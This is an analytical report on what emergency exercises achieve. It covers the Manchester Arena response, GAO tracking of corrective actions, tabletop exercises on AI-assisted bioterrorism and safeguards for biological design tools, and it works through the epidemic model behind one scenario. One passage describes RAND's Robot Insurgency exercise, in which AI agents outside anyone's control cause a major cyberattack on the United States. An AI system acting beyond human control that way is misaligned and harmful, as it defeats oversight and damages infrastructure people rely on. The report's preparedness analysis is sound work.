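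The Independent reported that in July 2016 another exercise, Sherman, had simulated a terrorist attack in the same room where the bomber struck ten months later. The scenario closely matched the attack, but the exercise did not prevent the failures. The hospitals had a less accurate scenario, but they corrected the problems they found within weeks. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals received patients in numbers they had planned for, while the police faced a confused scene and false reports of gunfire. Still, it suggests that what an organisation does after an exercise matters more than how closely the scenario matches the eventual attack.

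Covid-19 supports the same conclusion. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* lists failures that exercises had anticipated but that happened anyway, including shortages of equipment, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. It also lists some that exercises had missed, such as the shortage of diagnostic tests.

None of this evidence covers an emergency like a biological attack very well. Reddin and colleagues point out that the Manchester exercises simulated a sudden event with many casualties, whereas an epidemic builds up over weeks. A surgeon who remembers what she practised eight weeks ago can use it within an hour of a bombing. In an epidemic, she would have time to look things up, and the harder problem would be keeping many agencies working together for months.

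### Why lessons lapse

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied why American emergency services seemed to repeat their mistakes. They read reports on major incidents, but not exercises, from the previous two decades and spent a day with 11 senior incident managers. The recurring problems were in command, communications, planning, resource management, and public relations. A fire chief recalled that in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, nobody could walk two blocks without meeting another command post, but the posts did not coordinate.

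Their evidence that lessons recur is weaker than it looks. They asked the managers which problems they saw "on every incident", which invites the answer that problems recur, and they classified the reports without a formal scheme. The categories are also very broad. "Communications" covers both a hurricane that knocks down phone masts and an official who does not share information, so almost any large emergency will have a communications problem. The overloaded duty officer in Manchester is better evidence, because the same post in the same force failed in the same way.

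The managers' explanations are more useful. Agencies compete for money in ordinary times, so they have little reason to trust each other in a crisis. They send representatives to joint operations centres without the authority to make decisions, and each profession trains alone. This makes it hard to settle who should act on a lesson about coordination. If the police and the health department failed to share information, each can reasonably see the solution as the other's job. Agencies also often write their reports alone, and one agency cannot use its report to assign tasks to another. Even within a single department, as with Exercise Alice in England, officials may never assign the actions to anyone.

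Limited time and money are another obstacle. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) argues that people find it hard to stay prepared for an event that is unlikely on any given day, especially when preparing uses scarce time and resources. Unlike the exercise itself, the follow-up work usually has no date or budget, so it competes with whatever is urgent that week. The Manchester Arena Inquiry recommended that the government provide enough resources to capture the lessons of joint exercises, and create national and local systems to record those lessons and make sure that changes follow.

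Much of what an exercise teaches stays in people's heads, so when they leave, an organisation may be left with only its written instructions. Skryabina and colleagues found that the Manchester hospitals had relied too heavily on experienced staff who had recently taken part in exercises. One of these staff members panicked for a few minutes before finding the card that listed their tasks, and doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months.

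Some lessons are too vague to check, like the "robust" communication plan in one of the reports that Savoia and colleagues studied. Others rest on a false account of what happened. More than nine months after the Arena bombing, the leaders of Greater Manchester Police still wrongly believed that their duty officer had told the other services about Operation Plato, and the chief constable told an independent review that the force could prove it. Saunders accepted that the chief constable had not meant to deceive anyone, but the force could not fix the failure while its leaders were unaware of it.

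### Tracking corrective actions in the United States

*Biodefense* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the findings of exercises and real incidents with the response to Covid-19. According to HSToday, it identified 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which federal agencies had rehearsed biological emergencies together. The report found that long-standing problems had appeared again in the pandemic. This is good evidence that agencies had not solved those problems, but it does not show that the exercises were useless, since nobody knows how the response would have gone without them.

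Six states, the District of Columbia and seven local governments told GAO about trouble with communication and with getting vaccines and tests during the outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox, that reached the United States in 2022. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had run Crimson Contagion, had no department-wide programme for identifying and resolving recurring problems. Some of its agencies had their own programmes but did not coordinate them, and did not always consult the states and others involved. GAO recommended that HHS create a joint programme and include outside partners in it.

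By January 2026, 21 months after the recommendations, HHS had written procedures for the programme. GAO still classed both recommendations as only partially addressed, because HHS was waiting for a report on an exercise or a real response that would show the procedures in use. GAO is right to wait, because written procedures are no evidence that anybody follows them, as the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board showed in Britain.

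In February 2026 GAO made five more recommendations about two HHS programmes that fund preparedness in states and hospitals. One was that HHS collect and analyse information on the capabilities and gaps of the recipients. HHS agreed, and GAO expected a formal reply from the department in the summer. Without that information, HHS cannot easily tell whether a state that reported a problem in an exercise three years ago has fixed it.

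FEMA had a similar weakness. In May 2020 GAO found that FEMA had no formal way to document and track lessons and corrective actions, according to Legis1, which summarises a report by Congress's research service. FEMA's parent department agreed, and set up a programme for continuous improvement and a system for resolving issues, with timeframes for completing its reviews of disasters. The research service suggested that Congress might want to examine whether these changes work. Outsiders would struggle to check this for the largest exercises, because the government does not publish the results of the national-level exercises it is required by law to hold.

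As with Cygnus, this keeps the findings from people who did not take part but could have used them. The government could publish the list of corrective actions, with owners and deadlines, and withhold details that would help an attacker.

### The study that would settle it

To find out whether exercises improve real responses, researchers would need many similar organisations, perhaps 200 local health departments. They would randomly assign 100 to hold a functional exercise every year and the other 100 to spend the same staff time on ordinary work, so that well-run departments were split about evenly between the groups. They would choose their measures in advance, such as the hours between a suspicious laboratory result and the first call to the police, and take the times from phone and email records. The people judging each response would not know which departments had held exercises.

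Serious emergencies are so rare that a trial of whether exercises improve real responses would be almost impossible. If 200 departments each had a one-in-fifty chance of a serious emergency in any year, they would have about four a year between them. Suppose that half of the departments without exercises would meet a response target, and that exercises would raise this to 70%, a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 93 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four emergencies a year, the trial would last more than 46 years.

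Rules on exercises are another obstacle. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years, so a study could not include a group of English hospitals that held no exercises. Researchers could still compare frequent exercises with occasional ones, but the difference would be smaller and harder to detect. Officials would also have to defend the random assignment if a department assigned fewer exercises then handled a real emergency badly. Skryabina and colleagues could do their study only because an attack happened to follow two exercises within two months, and they noted that there was no established method for measuring the effect.

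A more practical trial would use common emergencies, such as outbreaks of food poisoning or clusters of measles. If each of the 200 departments handled four a year, researchers would have 800 to compare after one year, which is probably enough even though outbreaks in the same department tend to go similarly. They could use WHO's target of notifying the authorities within one day as a measure. The trial would show whether exercises make health departments faster at work they already do, but not whether they also help in a deliberate outbreak, when a department must work with detectives it has never met.

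## What have exercises on AI-assisted attacks found so far?

No AI-assisted attack has happened, so researchers cannot compare these exercises with a real response the way they did in Manchester. The available evidence is what experienced people said during tabletop exercises. Charities and research institutes organised the best-documented ones, often at conferences that senior people were already attending.

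### Two exercises at the Munich Security Conference

FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes an exercise held alongside the conference in February 2024. FP Analytics, the research arm of the company behind *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran it with CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. The 24 participants were senior people from governments, companies, universities and international bodies. They worked in pairs, some playing governments and others playing bodies such as WHO and the UN's disarmament office.

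In the first move, a new respiratory disease killed a fifth of the people it infected, and protective equipment ran short. Unexpected mutations led some scientists to suspect that somebody had engineered the virus. The pairs playing Africa's public health agency and India tried to secure vaccines and respirators. The pair playing WHO worked with a fictional AI coalition to counter rumours that vaccines designed with AI were dangerous. In the published account, no pair acted on the scientists' suspicion.

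The second move was set seven months later. A terrorist group claimed responsibility, and intelligence agencies established that it had used AI tools to design and produce the virus. The players shifted their attention to security. The pair playing the disarmament office triggered the UN's procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks, but warned that attribution would be difficult because the group's work and supplies had crossed several borders.

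The players' job was easier because they dealt with an epidemic first and learned about the crime only after a vaccine had eased the emergency. Real officials would probably have to treat patients and look for suspects in the same week, with only some odd mutations as evidence.

In the exercise, the vaccine came from a fictional consortium that ran a global vaccine library and used AI to work faster. FP Analytics then recommended a vaccine library as one promising approach. The library may be a good idea, but its success in the exercise is not evidence for it, because the designers wrote that success into the scenario.

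The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held its own tabletop exercise at the conference a year later, with 14 participants. In the scenario, a new enterovirus spread from the fictional country of Ankovia. One in ten infected people developed a paralysis that stopped their breathing, and all of those who did not get a ventilator died. The attackers were KILL-9, an apocalyptic group that included trained microbiologists and virologists. The group had posed as a start-up and used biological design tools.

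| Move | Situation | What participants discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 1: July 2026 | About 55,000 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries; signs of genetic engineering; ventilators run short | What design tools are, how the attackers might have used them, and which safeguards were missing |
| 2: August 2026 | About 363,000 cases and 9,700 deaths; WHO declares a pandemic emergency; authorities identify KILL-9 | The particular risks and benefits of design tools |
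| 3: August 2027 | About 857 million cases and 60 million deaths; vaccination begins | Which measures would prevent a repeat, with participants acting as an international commission of inquiry |

The right-hand column contains almost nothing about the response. Ventilators ran out in the first move, but the organisers did not ask anyone to decide who should get one. Nobody had to close a border or divide up the vaccine, and a computer model had fixed the number of cases beforehand. Investigators learned about the design tools by searching KILL-9's compound, so nobody had to ask an AI company for its records.

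This design was reasonable because the organisers wanted to explore ways of preventing misuse, but it means a health ministry will find little in the results to help with its emergency plan.

### What the Munich participants concluded about the threat

Severance and colleagues report six findings from the NTI exercise:

1. The scenario was plausible, and serious enough to justify early action.
2. AI was lowering the barriers to developing biological weapons and increasing the harm they could do.
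3. Existing security arrangements could not deal with the threat, though governments had many opportunities to intervene.
4. The developers of biological AI could take the lead in making it safer.
5. Governments needed an official international forum on the subject.
6. Safeguards should not unduly restrict useful science.

Participants supported the first finding by pointing to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda, both of which had tried to develop biological weapons. Such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because police or intelligence agencies caught them in time. The participants thought AI could supply the missing expertise. It is less obvious that AI would help a group avoid getting caught, and the group in the scenario had been buying equipment and materials under a false identity.

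The 14 also gave their opinion after working through a vivid story in which the attack had already succeeded. They included experts in counterterrorism, biotechnology and public health, so their judgment that such an attack could happen deserves some weight, but it is not an estimate of how likely one is.

The main technical disagreement was over how much practical laboratory skill an attacker would need. Some participants imagined a near future in which a user would describe a goal to a language model, which would then direct design tools and robotic laboratories with little human help. Others stressed that an attacker would still need tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from instructions.

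The two sides largely disagreed about how soon automated laboratories would replace trained laboratory workers, and who would be able to use them. Discussion could not settle that, and neither could the scenario, because its designers had given KILL-9 trained scientists. The scenario therefore showed what a skilled group might do with design tools, but not whether beginners could do the same, which matters most for estimating how many groups might attempt an attack.

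Participants also considered governments that might want such weapons. One argued that states already have the experts they need and so have less use for AI. Others thought AI could still make a state's weapons more effective, and that the only feasible way to stop a state from using AI for this was to influence the state's intentions.

### How participants rated the safeguards

In the third move, the organisers presented six kinds of safeguard against the misuse of design tools. Participants considered how effective and feasible each would be and how much it would hold back science, and then whether to adopt it, reject it or explore it further.

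| Safeguard | Would it work? | Is it feasible? | What participants argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access: users prove who they are and why they need a powerful tool | Moderately to highly effective | Yes | Unlikely to hold back science if done well, but must be fair to researchers from all regions |
| Incentives, such as grants for good practice | Generally supported | Mostly within individual countries | Funders could make safety a condition of grants |
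| Built-in screening: the tool refuses or flags dangerous designs | Medium to high | Medium | The technology is immature; one participant said the tools "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Easy | They could become "security theater" |
| Punishment, such as prosecutions and sanctions | Participants sharply divided | Doubtful between countries | May work only where a national government can enforce it |
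| Controls on data used to train models | Disputed | Low | The data are already public, and restrictions would impede research |

Managed access received the highest rating and data controls the lowest, but a government considering data controls should not treat that rating as strong evidence against them. Participants mainly objected that huge amounts of biological data are already in public databases. That is true, but the organisers' written proposal covered only data that were not yet public or that scientists would produce in future. Severance and colleagues acknowledge that there was little discussion of private or future data.

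One difficulty with managed access is that academics are used to publishing their tools openly. Participants suggested that a managed system could keep most of the practical advantages of open publication, such as easy access and letting other scientists check the work. That might persuade developers of new tools to adopt it, but it would not restrict copies of existing tools that people have already downloaded.

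Several participants named the DNA synthesis industry as a model. Its companies make genetic material to order, and many voluntarily screen their customers and orders. Two of the 14 participants worked for one such company, Twist Bioscience. They knew more than anyone else present about how screening works, but they had an interest in the reputation of voluntary rules. The report does not attribute remarks to individuals or give the number of participants who held each view, so readers cannot tell whether the praise came from these two or how many others shared it.

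The report's four recommendations come from Severance and colleagues, who state that participants do not necessarily share them. The recommendations are to fund research on safeguards, set up national AI safety institutes that also cover biology, work through a global platform on best practice, and use AI for biological defence. None of the six findings mentions national institutes. Participants did want an international forum, though they had little interest in entirely new regimes, and the report says NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum deserves wider support. The participants' wish for a forum is not an endorsement of NTI's, though NTI may well be the right host.

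The participants also doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, could keep up with AI. At the following year's conference, NTI hosted a discussion about modernising the treaty (NTI, 2026).

### Advising an American president

RAND, a US research organisation, wanted to know what a president's advisers would need in a crisis caused by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of one scenario with 119 participants, drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and non-state groups race to obtain similar weapons.

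The pandemic in Viral Uplift starts with an accident, not a deliberate release, so it does not count as an AI-assisted attack. The exercise is still relevant because its players had to think about attacks that might follow. Unlike a terrorist attack, the accident may leave nobody to punish for the outbreak, but every group that wants such a weapon can still see what one would do.

The scenario is part of a series of exercises about crises that advanced AI might cause. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on a different scenario, describes how the series works. Ten to 16 people take part in each run. They usually play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on intelligence reports and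 public information, and they question the expert, discuss options and recommend one to the president. In a second move, they receive new information and advise the president again.

Each run takes two hours and the players do not need to prepare, so RAND can repeat the same scenario with many groups. Note-takers record what each group says, and researchers look for what recurs. Repetition makes it less likely that one persuasive participant will shape the findings, which can happen when an exercise is held only once.

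The participants' advice in Viral Uplift consistently depended on four judgments, according to Shenk and colleagues.

The first question was whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats, making familiar dangers worse, or a game changer. An adviser who sees it as a force multiplier might ask for more money for existing defences, while one who sees it as a game changer might want new powers over AI companies.

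The second question was whether it is more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on particular groups and governments. Restricting models affects everyone who uses them, including vaccine researchers, while focusing on particular groups works only if intelligence agencies know who they are.

The third concerned the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. If a rival government appears to be developing an AI-designed virus, its opponents must decide what evidence would justify sanctions or military action. Both waiting for certainty and acting on a mistaken report could be dangerous.

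The fourth was how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, which the Munich participants had also discussed.

This result is useful because it came from the players, and the designers could not have decided it in advance as they did the accident. It suggests that officials could spend the first hour of an emergency meeting arguing about these questions unless they have worked on them beforehand, but it does not show which answers are right.

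RAND's report on the other scenario, Robot Insurgency, adds a fifth question, which is who was responsible for the attack. The United States suffers an enormous cyberattack, and the second move reveals that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Over four runs, participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also noted that people who understand AI models work mostly in private companies, so the government would probably need those companies' help with the investigation. Investigators of an outbreak would work with different evidence, but a president would have the same reason to want to know who was responsible before acting.

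### Why early warning came first

Participants in Viral Uplift ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the United States needed most. They also wanted the government to monitor who was trying to obtain biological weapons and to do more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

Early warning may have ranked first partly because people on every side of the argument can support it, whether they want to restrict AI models or would rather pursue terrorists. It would be just as useful against a natural epidemic, which makes it a sensible investment but means that its ranking shows little about what is special about AI. The exercise also recorded only that the players wanted better surveillance, and a two-hour discussion cannot show whether a better system would have caught the virus in time to change anything.

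Shenk and colleagues also propose playbooks, which in RAND's series are response plans that officials write and check before a crisis. The Viral Uplift playbooks suggest how to handle the four disputed issues with the capabilities that participants asked for. In the cyberattack report, players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and they thought the United States had not yet done the work needed to write one. A playbook for an AI-generated virus would need to be equally specific, for instance about who asks an AI company to suspend a model and on what evidence.

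Girven, who co-wrote the report on Viral Uplift, says the aim of the series is preparedness, not prediction, so it would be a mistake to cite Viral Uplift as RAND's forecast of how a pandemic will begin. The team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios at that point, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition.

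### An outbreak on a warship and at a music festival

In June 2026 CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center held The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure, a tabletop exercise at a global health conference in Malaysia. Senior defence and health leaders from Asia, Europe, Africa and North America took part. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) describes a scenario in which a new pathogen strikes a port city, infecting people aboard a moored warship and at a music festival.

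The title refers to the goal, endorsed by the G7 and G20, of having vaccines and other medical countermeasures ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Hebbeler and colleagues cite modelling that suggests meeting this goal for Covid-19 vaccines might have saved more than eight million lives.

Their account does not mention AI. The closest it comes is referring to engineered pathogens and to rapid design tools for countermeasures, and the scenario leaves the pathogen's origin open. The exercise is still relevant to an AI-assisted attack because officials might know no more in the first weeks of one than these players did. They would need a diagnostic test and a vaccine before they knew who was responsible.

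Participants from both sectors gave the highest priority to sustained joint investment in research on countermeasures. They also wanted civilian and military systems to work together more easily. Armed forces have ships, aircraft and medical staff that a health ministry may need, but the two sides have to agree in advance how to share supplies, staff and data. Participants also gave priority to equity, asking for products that suit places with few resources, such as single-dose vaccines that need less refrigeration. The same features would help a military unit far from a hospital.

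Most of these requests are sensible, but the exercise was not a neutral test of the 100-day goal, because CEPI, which leads the work on that goal, designed it with its partners around how to achieve it. The participants then emphasised that the tools in the 100 Days framework are critical. They may be right, but a tabletop exercise cannot show whether a vaccine would be ready in 100 days, and nobody asked the participants to choose between that goal and alternatives such as spending the same money on hospitals.

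The same caution applies to all the rankings. The NTI participants were asked about safeguards for design tools and favoured managed access. RAND's players were advising a president and wanted warning of the next outbreak, while CEPI's participants put countermeasures first. These answers are compatible, but a finance minister could not use them to decide which of the three to fund first.

### Who took part, and what nobody tried

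The exercises produced several of the same findings, such as the value of early warning and of settling arrangements before a crisis. This agreement is less impressive because the exercises shared some of the same people and funders. CEPI supported the 2024 exercise and helped to run the 2026 one, and its chair, Jane Halton, took part in the NTI exercise held between them. Elizabeth Cameron of Brown University also took part in the NTI exercise, and she co-wrote the article about the one in Malaysia. Gerald Epstein, another NTI participant, is a RAND scientist. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the NTI exercise and is among the donors to RAND's series, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

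Few people know much about both AI and biological weapons, so some overlap among those involved is unavoidable. But this overlap resembles the problem with Dark Winter and its successors, where one small group kept designing the exercises and finding the same faults.

Governments have been involved in other exercises on AI. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise with CIGI, a think tank (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). In July 2026, members of the US Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Governments may also have rehearsed responses to AI-assisted biological attacks in private, since they do not publish all their exercises.

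All four exercises on biological threats were tabletops, and they left different parts of the problem alone.

| Exercise | What participants worked through | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics, 2024 | Vaccine supply; rumours about AI; the shift to security after a group claimed responsibility | Acting on an unconfirmed suspicion; running a criminal investigation and a health response at once |
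| NTI at Munich, 2025 | How AI changes the threat; six kinds of safeguard | Nearly all of the response, including who gets ventilators and vaccines |
| Viral Uplift, 2026 | Advice to a president during a pandemic and a race for weapons | The response to a deliberate release; whether better surveillance would have given enough warning |
| The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure, 2026 | What health and defence organisations should invest in and share | Anything specific to AI; whether a vaccine could be ready in 100 days |

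## How far do a scenario's assumptions decide its outcome?

Severance and colleagues include an appendix with the computer model that set the death toll in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Munich exercise, so a reader with a calculator can work out how much of the toll depends on each assumption. Much of it depends on a few numbers for which the designers could reasonably have chosen other values.

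### How the model works

Two modellers at the consultancy Deloitte built a compartmental model, which sorts a population into groups and calculates how many people move between them each day. Nearly everyone starts out susceptible. A person who catches the virus becomes exposed, which means infected but not yet contagious. After four days, on average, that person becomes infectious, and ten days later either recovers or develops a paralysis that stops their breathing. Paralysed patients usually recover if they get a ventilator and die if they don't.

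The number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infectious and what share of the population is still susceptible. As the epidemic grows, more of an infectious person's contacts have already had the virus, so growth slows, an effect called saturation.

| Assumption | Value | Where the designers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start | 2.4 | Estimates for 2022 outbreaks of a related natural virus |
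| Time from infection to becoming contagious | 4 days | Data on the same natural virus |
| Contagious period | 10 days | Data on the same natural virus |
| Cut in transmission from masks, distancing and similar measures | 40%, from day 30 | Studies of Covid-19 |
| Infected people who need a ventilator | 10% | Chosen for the scenario |
| Of those, share who reach treatment | 90% | Chosen for the scenario |
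| Survival on a ventilator | 95% | Studies of ventilated patients |
| Vaccine available | From day 400 | Chosen for the scenario |

The designers also assumed that the vaccine worked perfectly and that health workers could give four million doses a day worldwide. At that pace, giving one dose to each of the 7.9 billion people in the model would take more than five years. Neither assumption affects the published toll, which stops on the day vaccination begins.

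The model does not include AI. A natural virus with the same properties would produce the same curve, so the attackers' design tools affect the toll only through the properties the designers gave the virus.

### How fast cases grow

At the start, each infectious person infects 2.4 others over ten days, or 0.24 a day. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the exposed and infectious groups grow by the same proportion each day, which can be called r. The exposed group gains 0.24 people a day for every infectious person and loses a quarter of its own members, who become infectious. The infectious group gains those people and loses a tenth of its own members. For both groups to grow at the rate r, two equations must hold:

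(r + 0.25) × exposed = 0.24 × infectious

(r + 0.1) × infectious = 0.25 × exposed

Multiplying them together cancels the sizes of the groups and leaves:

(r + 0.25)(r + 0.1) = 0.25 × 0.24

The solution is r = 0.081, so cases grow by about 8% a day and double every 8.5 days. *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* gives an equivalent formula for any model with these groups.

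On day 30 the 40% cut lowers the transmission rate from 0.24 to 0.144. The same equation then gives r = 0.029, so cases double about every 24 days. The table shows the results for other cuts.

| Cut in transmission | Reproduction number | Cases double every | Infected people after 100 days, for every 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 8.5 days | 3.4 million |
| 15% | 2.0 | 11 days | 540,000 |
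| 30% | 1.7 | 16 days | 75,000 |
| 40% (the scenario) | 1.4 | 24 days | 18,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 50 days | 4,000 |
| 60% | 0.96 | Cases fall | 750 |

If the designers had assumed a cut of 50% instead of 40%, infections would have doubled about every 50 days. Over the scenario's 370 days between the cut and the vaccine, this slower growth would have left about 280 times fewer people infected, before accounting for saturation.

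It is hard to say which cut in transmission is realistic. *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries* describes inconsistent evidence on how well particular measures worked against Covid-19. *Geographical Variation in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Potential in Massachusetts* reports that the state's reproduction number fell by about 15% after the first major measures, school closures and limits on gatherings. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* reports that England's lockdown in early 2021 coincided with a fall of about 29%, though the country already had other restrictions.

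Larger cuts are also possible. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* covers 170 countries and finds that in most of them the number fell below 1 in early 2020 only after governments had brought in major measures. Getting below 1 would take a cut of 58% for the virus in the Munich scenario. So 40% is a defensible middle value, but the evidence would also support a value high enough to end the pandemic or one low enough to make it far worse.

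The designers also kept the cut at 40% for more than a year. Tens of millions of people die in the scenario during that time, but governments and citizens do nothing more to avoid infection, and they don't tire of the restrictions either.

### Checking the formula against the published counts

Between 15 July and 12 August 2026, cases in the scenario rose from 54,712 to 363,333, a 6.6-fold increase in 28 days. They would have risen 9.7-fold at the early pace and 2.3-fold at the pace after the cut. The published figure lies between the two, which is consistent with the cut taking effect during that period. If day 400 is 14 August 2027, when the vaccine arrives, then day 30 is 9 August 2026, which is also within the period. With the cut on that date, the formula gives a roughly eightfold rise, a little more than the published figure.

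The formula fails over the following year, giving a 42,000-fold rise to 15 billion cases, about twice the number of people in the model. The published total is 856,763,136, a rise of about 2,400-fold.

The formula leaves out saturation, which explains some of the difference. But only 11% of the population had caught the virus by then, too few for saturation to explain all of it. A rough calculation that allows for saturation, and treats the world as one evenly mixed population, still gives more than three billion cases.

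The most likely explanation is that the modellers ran six regions of the world separately and started some with far fewer infections than others. At a doubling time of 24 days, a region that starts with a thousandth of another's infections is about eight months behind it. One region could be running out of people to infect while the epidemic in another had hardly begun. The starting numbers must have affected the toll a good deal, but the appendix does not give them, so outsiders cannot reproduce the exact figure.

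Saturation also narrows the gap between a 40% and a 50% cut, because only the larger outbreak runs short of people to infect. The same rough calculation, which treats the world as one evenly mixed population, gives about 200 million total cases with a 50% cut and more than three billion with a 40% cut. The gap is still more than 15-fold, down from 280-fold.

The formula also ignores infections passed on by paralysed patients, whom the designers made a quarter as contagious as other patients. Including these infections would speed up growth slightly. The full model also simplifies, by assuming that people of every age are equally likely to catch the virus and that everybody within a region mixes with everybody else.

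### How many patients die

By the scenario's last count, 60 million people had died, about 7% of those infected. That fatality rate depends mostly on the supply of ventilators. One infected person in ten becomes severely ill. If ventilators never ran out, 90% of severe patients would reach treatment and 95% of those would survive, so about 14.5% of severe patients would die, or about 1.5% of everyone infected. With no ventilators, every severe patient would die, or 10% of everyone infected.

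The designers gave the world about 658,000 ventilators, a number they estimated from intensive care beds. Each severe patient needs one for 28 days, so hospitals can ventilate about 23,500 new patients a day. They reach that limit when about 260,000 people catch the virus each day, and almost every severe patient beyond that limit dies. The ventilators are also unevenly distributed, with 21.5 per 100,000 people in the Americas and 3.1 in Africa.

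If ventilators had never run out, the same 857 million cases would have led to about 12 million deaths. An unlimited supply is unrealistic for an outbreak of this size, so the designers were right to include a shortage. But they gave each region a fixed number of ventilators for a pandemic lasting more than a year. In a real pandemic, governments would probably buy more, although they might struggle to find staff to operate them.

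The 7% is also slightly lower than the designers' own assumptions imply. Many people in the final count had caught the virus in the previous two weeks and had not had time to become severely ill, so some would have died later.

The assumptions about transmission and ventilators reinforce each other. A bigger cut in transmission would mean fewer patients arriving at once, so hospitals could treat a larger share of them.

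The 60 million deaths were therefore scripted, as was the toll in Dark Winter, whose designers had each smallpox patient infect ten others. The number gave the Munich participants a reason to take the discussion seriously, but it is not a forecast of what an AI-assisted attack would do. The participants judged the scenario plausible because of the attackers and their tools, so their judgment is not evidence for the size of the death toll.

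### Why designers fix the outcome

Organisers of exercises often say that their numbers are not forecasts. Event 201, the coronavirus exercise of October 2019, ended with 65 million simulated deaths. When a real coronavirus appeared weeks later, people asked whether the exercise had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that its model's inputs did not resemble the new virus.

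Rivers (2019), in *Event 201 Model*, described the model as showing a pandemic without adequate control measures. She used a reproduction number of 1.7 and assumed that 7% of infected people would die. She warned that people change their behaviour in real outbreaks, which tends to slow the spread, whereas in models of this type the epidemic continues on its course. Planners who use such numbers outside exercises add similar warnings. CDC said that the scenarios in its *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios*, which left out the effects of distancing and other changes in behaviour, were not predictions.

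The exercise's numbers need careful reading because it reported only severe cases, on the assumption that health authorities would probably miss mild ones. About 14% of the reported patients died, twice the share for everyone infected.

Designers still have good reasons to write the outcome in advance. In *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* (Contagion), Eric Toner, who directed Event 201, calls the centre's exercises "primarily educational tools" meant to show leaders how disruptive a severe pandemic could be. Leaders would learn little about that disruption if they could stop the virus in the first hour of the exercise.

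A script also guarantees that participants reach the subjects the organisers want them to discuss. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes a set of influenza exercises whose designers first agreed on a few issues with local officials, including hospital overload and the use of antiviral medicines, and then wrote a scenario that led to each. If the players' decisions had controlled the epidemic, a good early decision could have prevented the hospital overload before anyone discussed it.

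Organisers also fix the course of an epidemic so that they can compare players' answers. *Urban Outbreak 2019 Pre-Analytic "Quick Look"* (Davies, Brightman and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-day exercise in which 50 experienced responders dealt with an epidemic in Olympia, an invented city of 21 million. Players could choose any actions, up to three priorities in each move, but the epidemic still grew exponentially in the second move and paused in the third. The organisers could therefore put the same questions to soldiers, aid workers and company staff at the same stages, and differences between their answers came from the players rather than from different epidemics.

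A fixed death toll did little harm in Munich, where nobody had to manage the outbreak, but it does not suit an exercise about the response. Officials who close schools and then receive the same death count as officials who left them open may conclude that closures make no difference, when the designers had never made the death count depend on closures.

### Letting players change the outcome

Arizona State University connected a computer model to a tabletop exercise about pandemic influenza on 10 April 2008. *A New Method of Exercising Pandemic Preparedness Through an Interactive Simulation* (Araz, Jehn and colleagues, 2010) describes how university leaders and their emergency staff worked through four stages of an outbreak while the model ran. The model had the same basic groups as the one for Munich, and it also divided the university into commuting students, students in residence halls,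 faculty and staff.

At critical points the organisers paused the model and asked the players to decide, for example, whether to cancel classes and suspend operations. If they did, the model moved commuting students off campus, where they met fewer people, while students living in the halls stayed and kept meeting many. The players then saw how infections, deaths and demand on the campus health service changed. Araz and colleagues concluded from the results that the timing of a closure had a critical effect on how badly the university suffered.

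That finding came from a model in which the designers had assumed that commuting students would stay at home. If those students had gone to parties instead, an early closure would have achieved less. The modellers had also adjusted the contact rates, 50 people a day off campus and 75 in the halls, until the model matched estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic. So the players' decisions affected the outcome, but only through effects that the designers had chosen.

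Players could partly test the exercise's assumptions by changing the death rate, the contact rate and other features of the disease and seeing what happened. But the organisers acknowledged that they had given players no live statistical information about these values, so players could see that an assumption mattered without knowing which value to believe.

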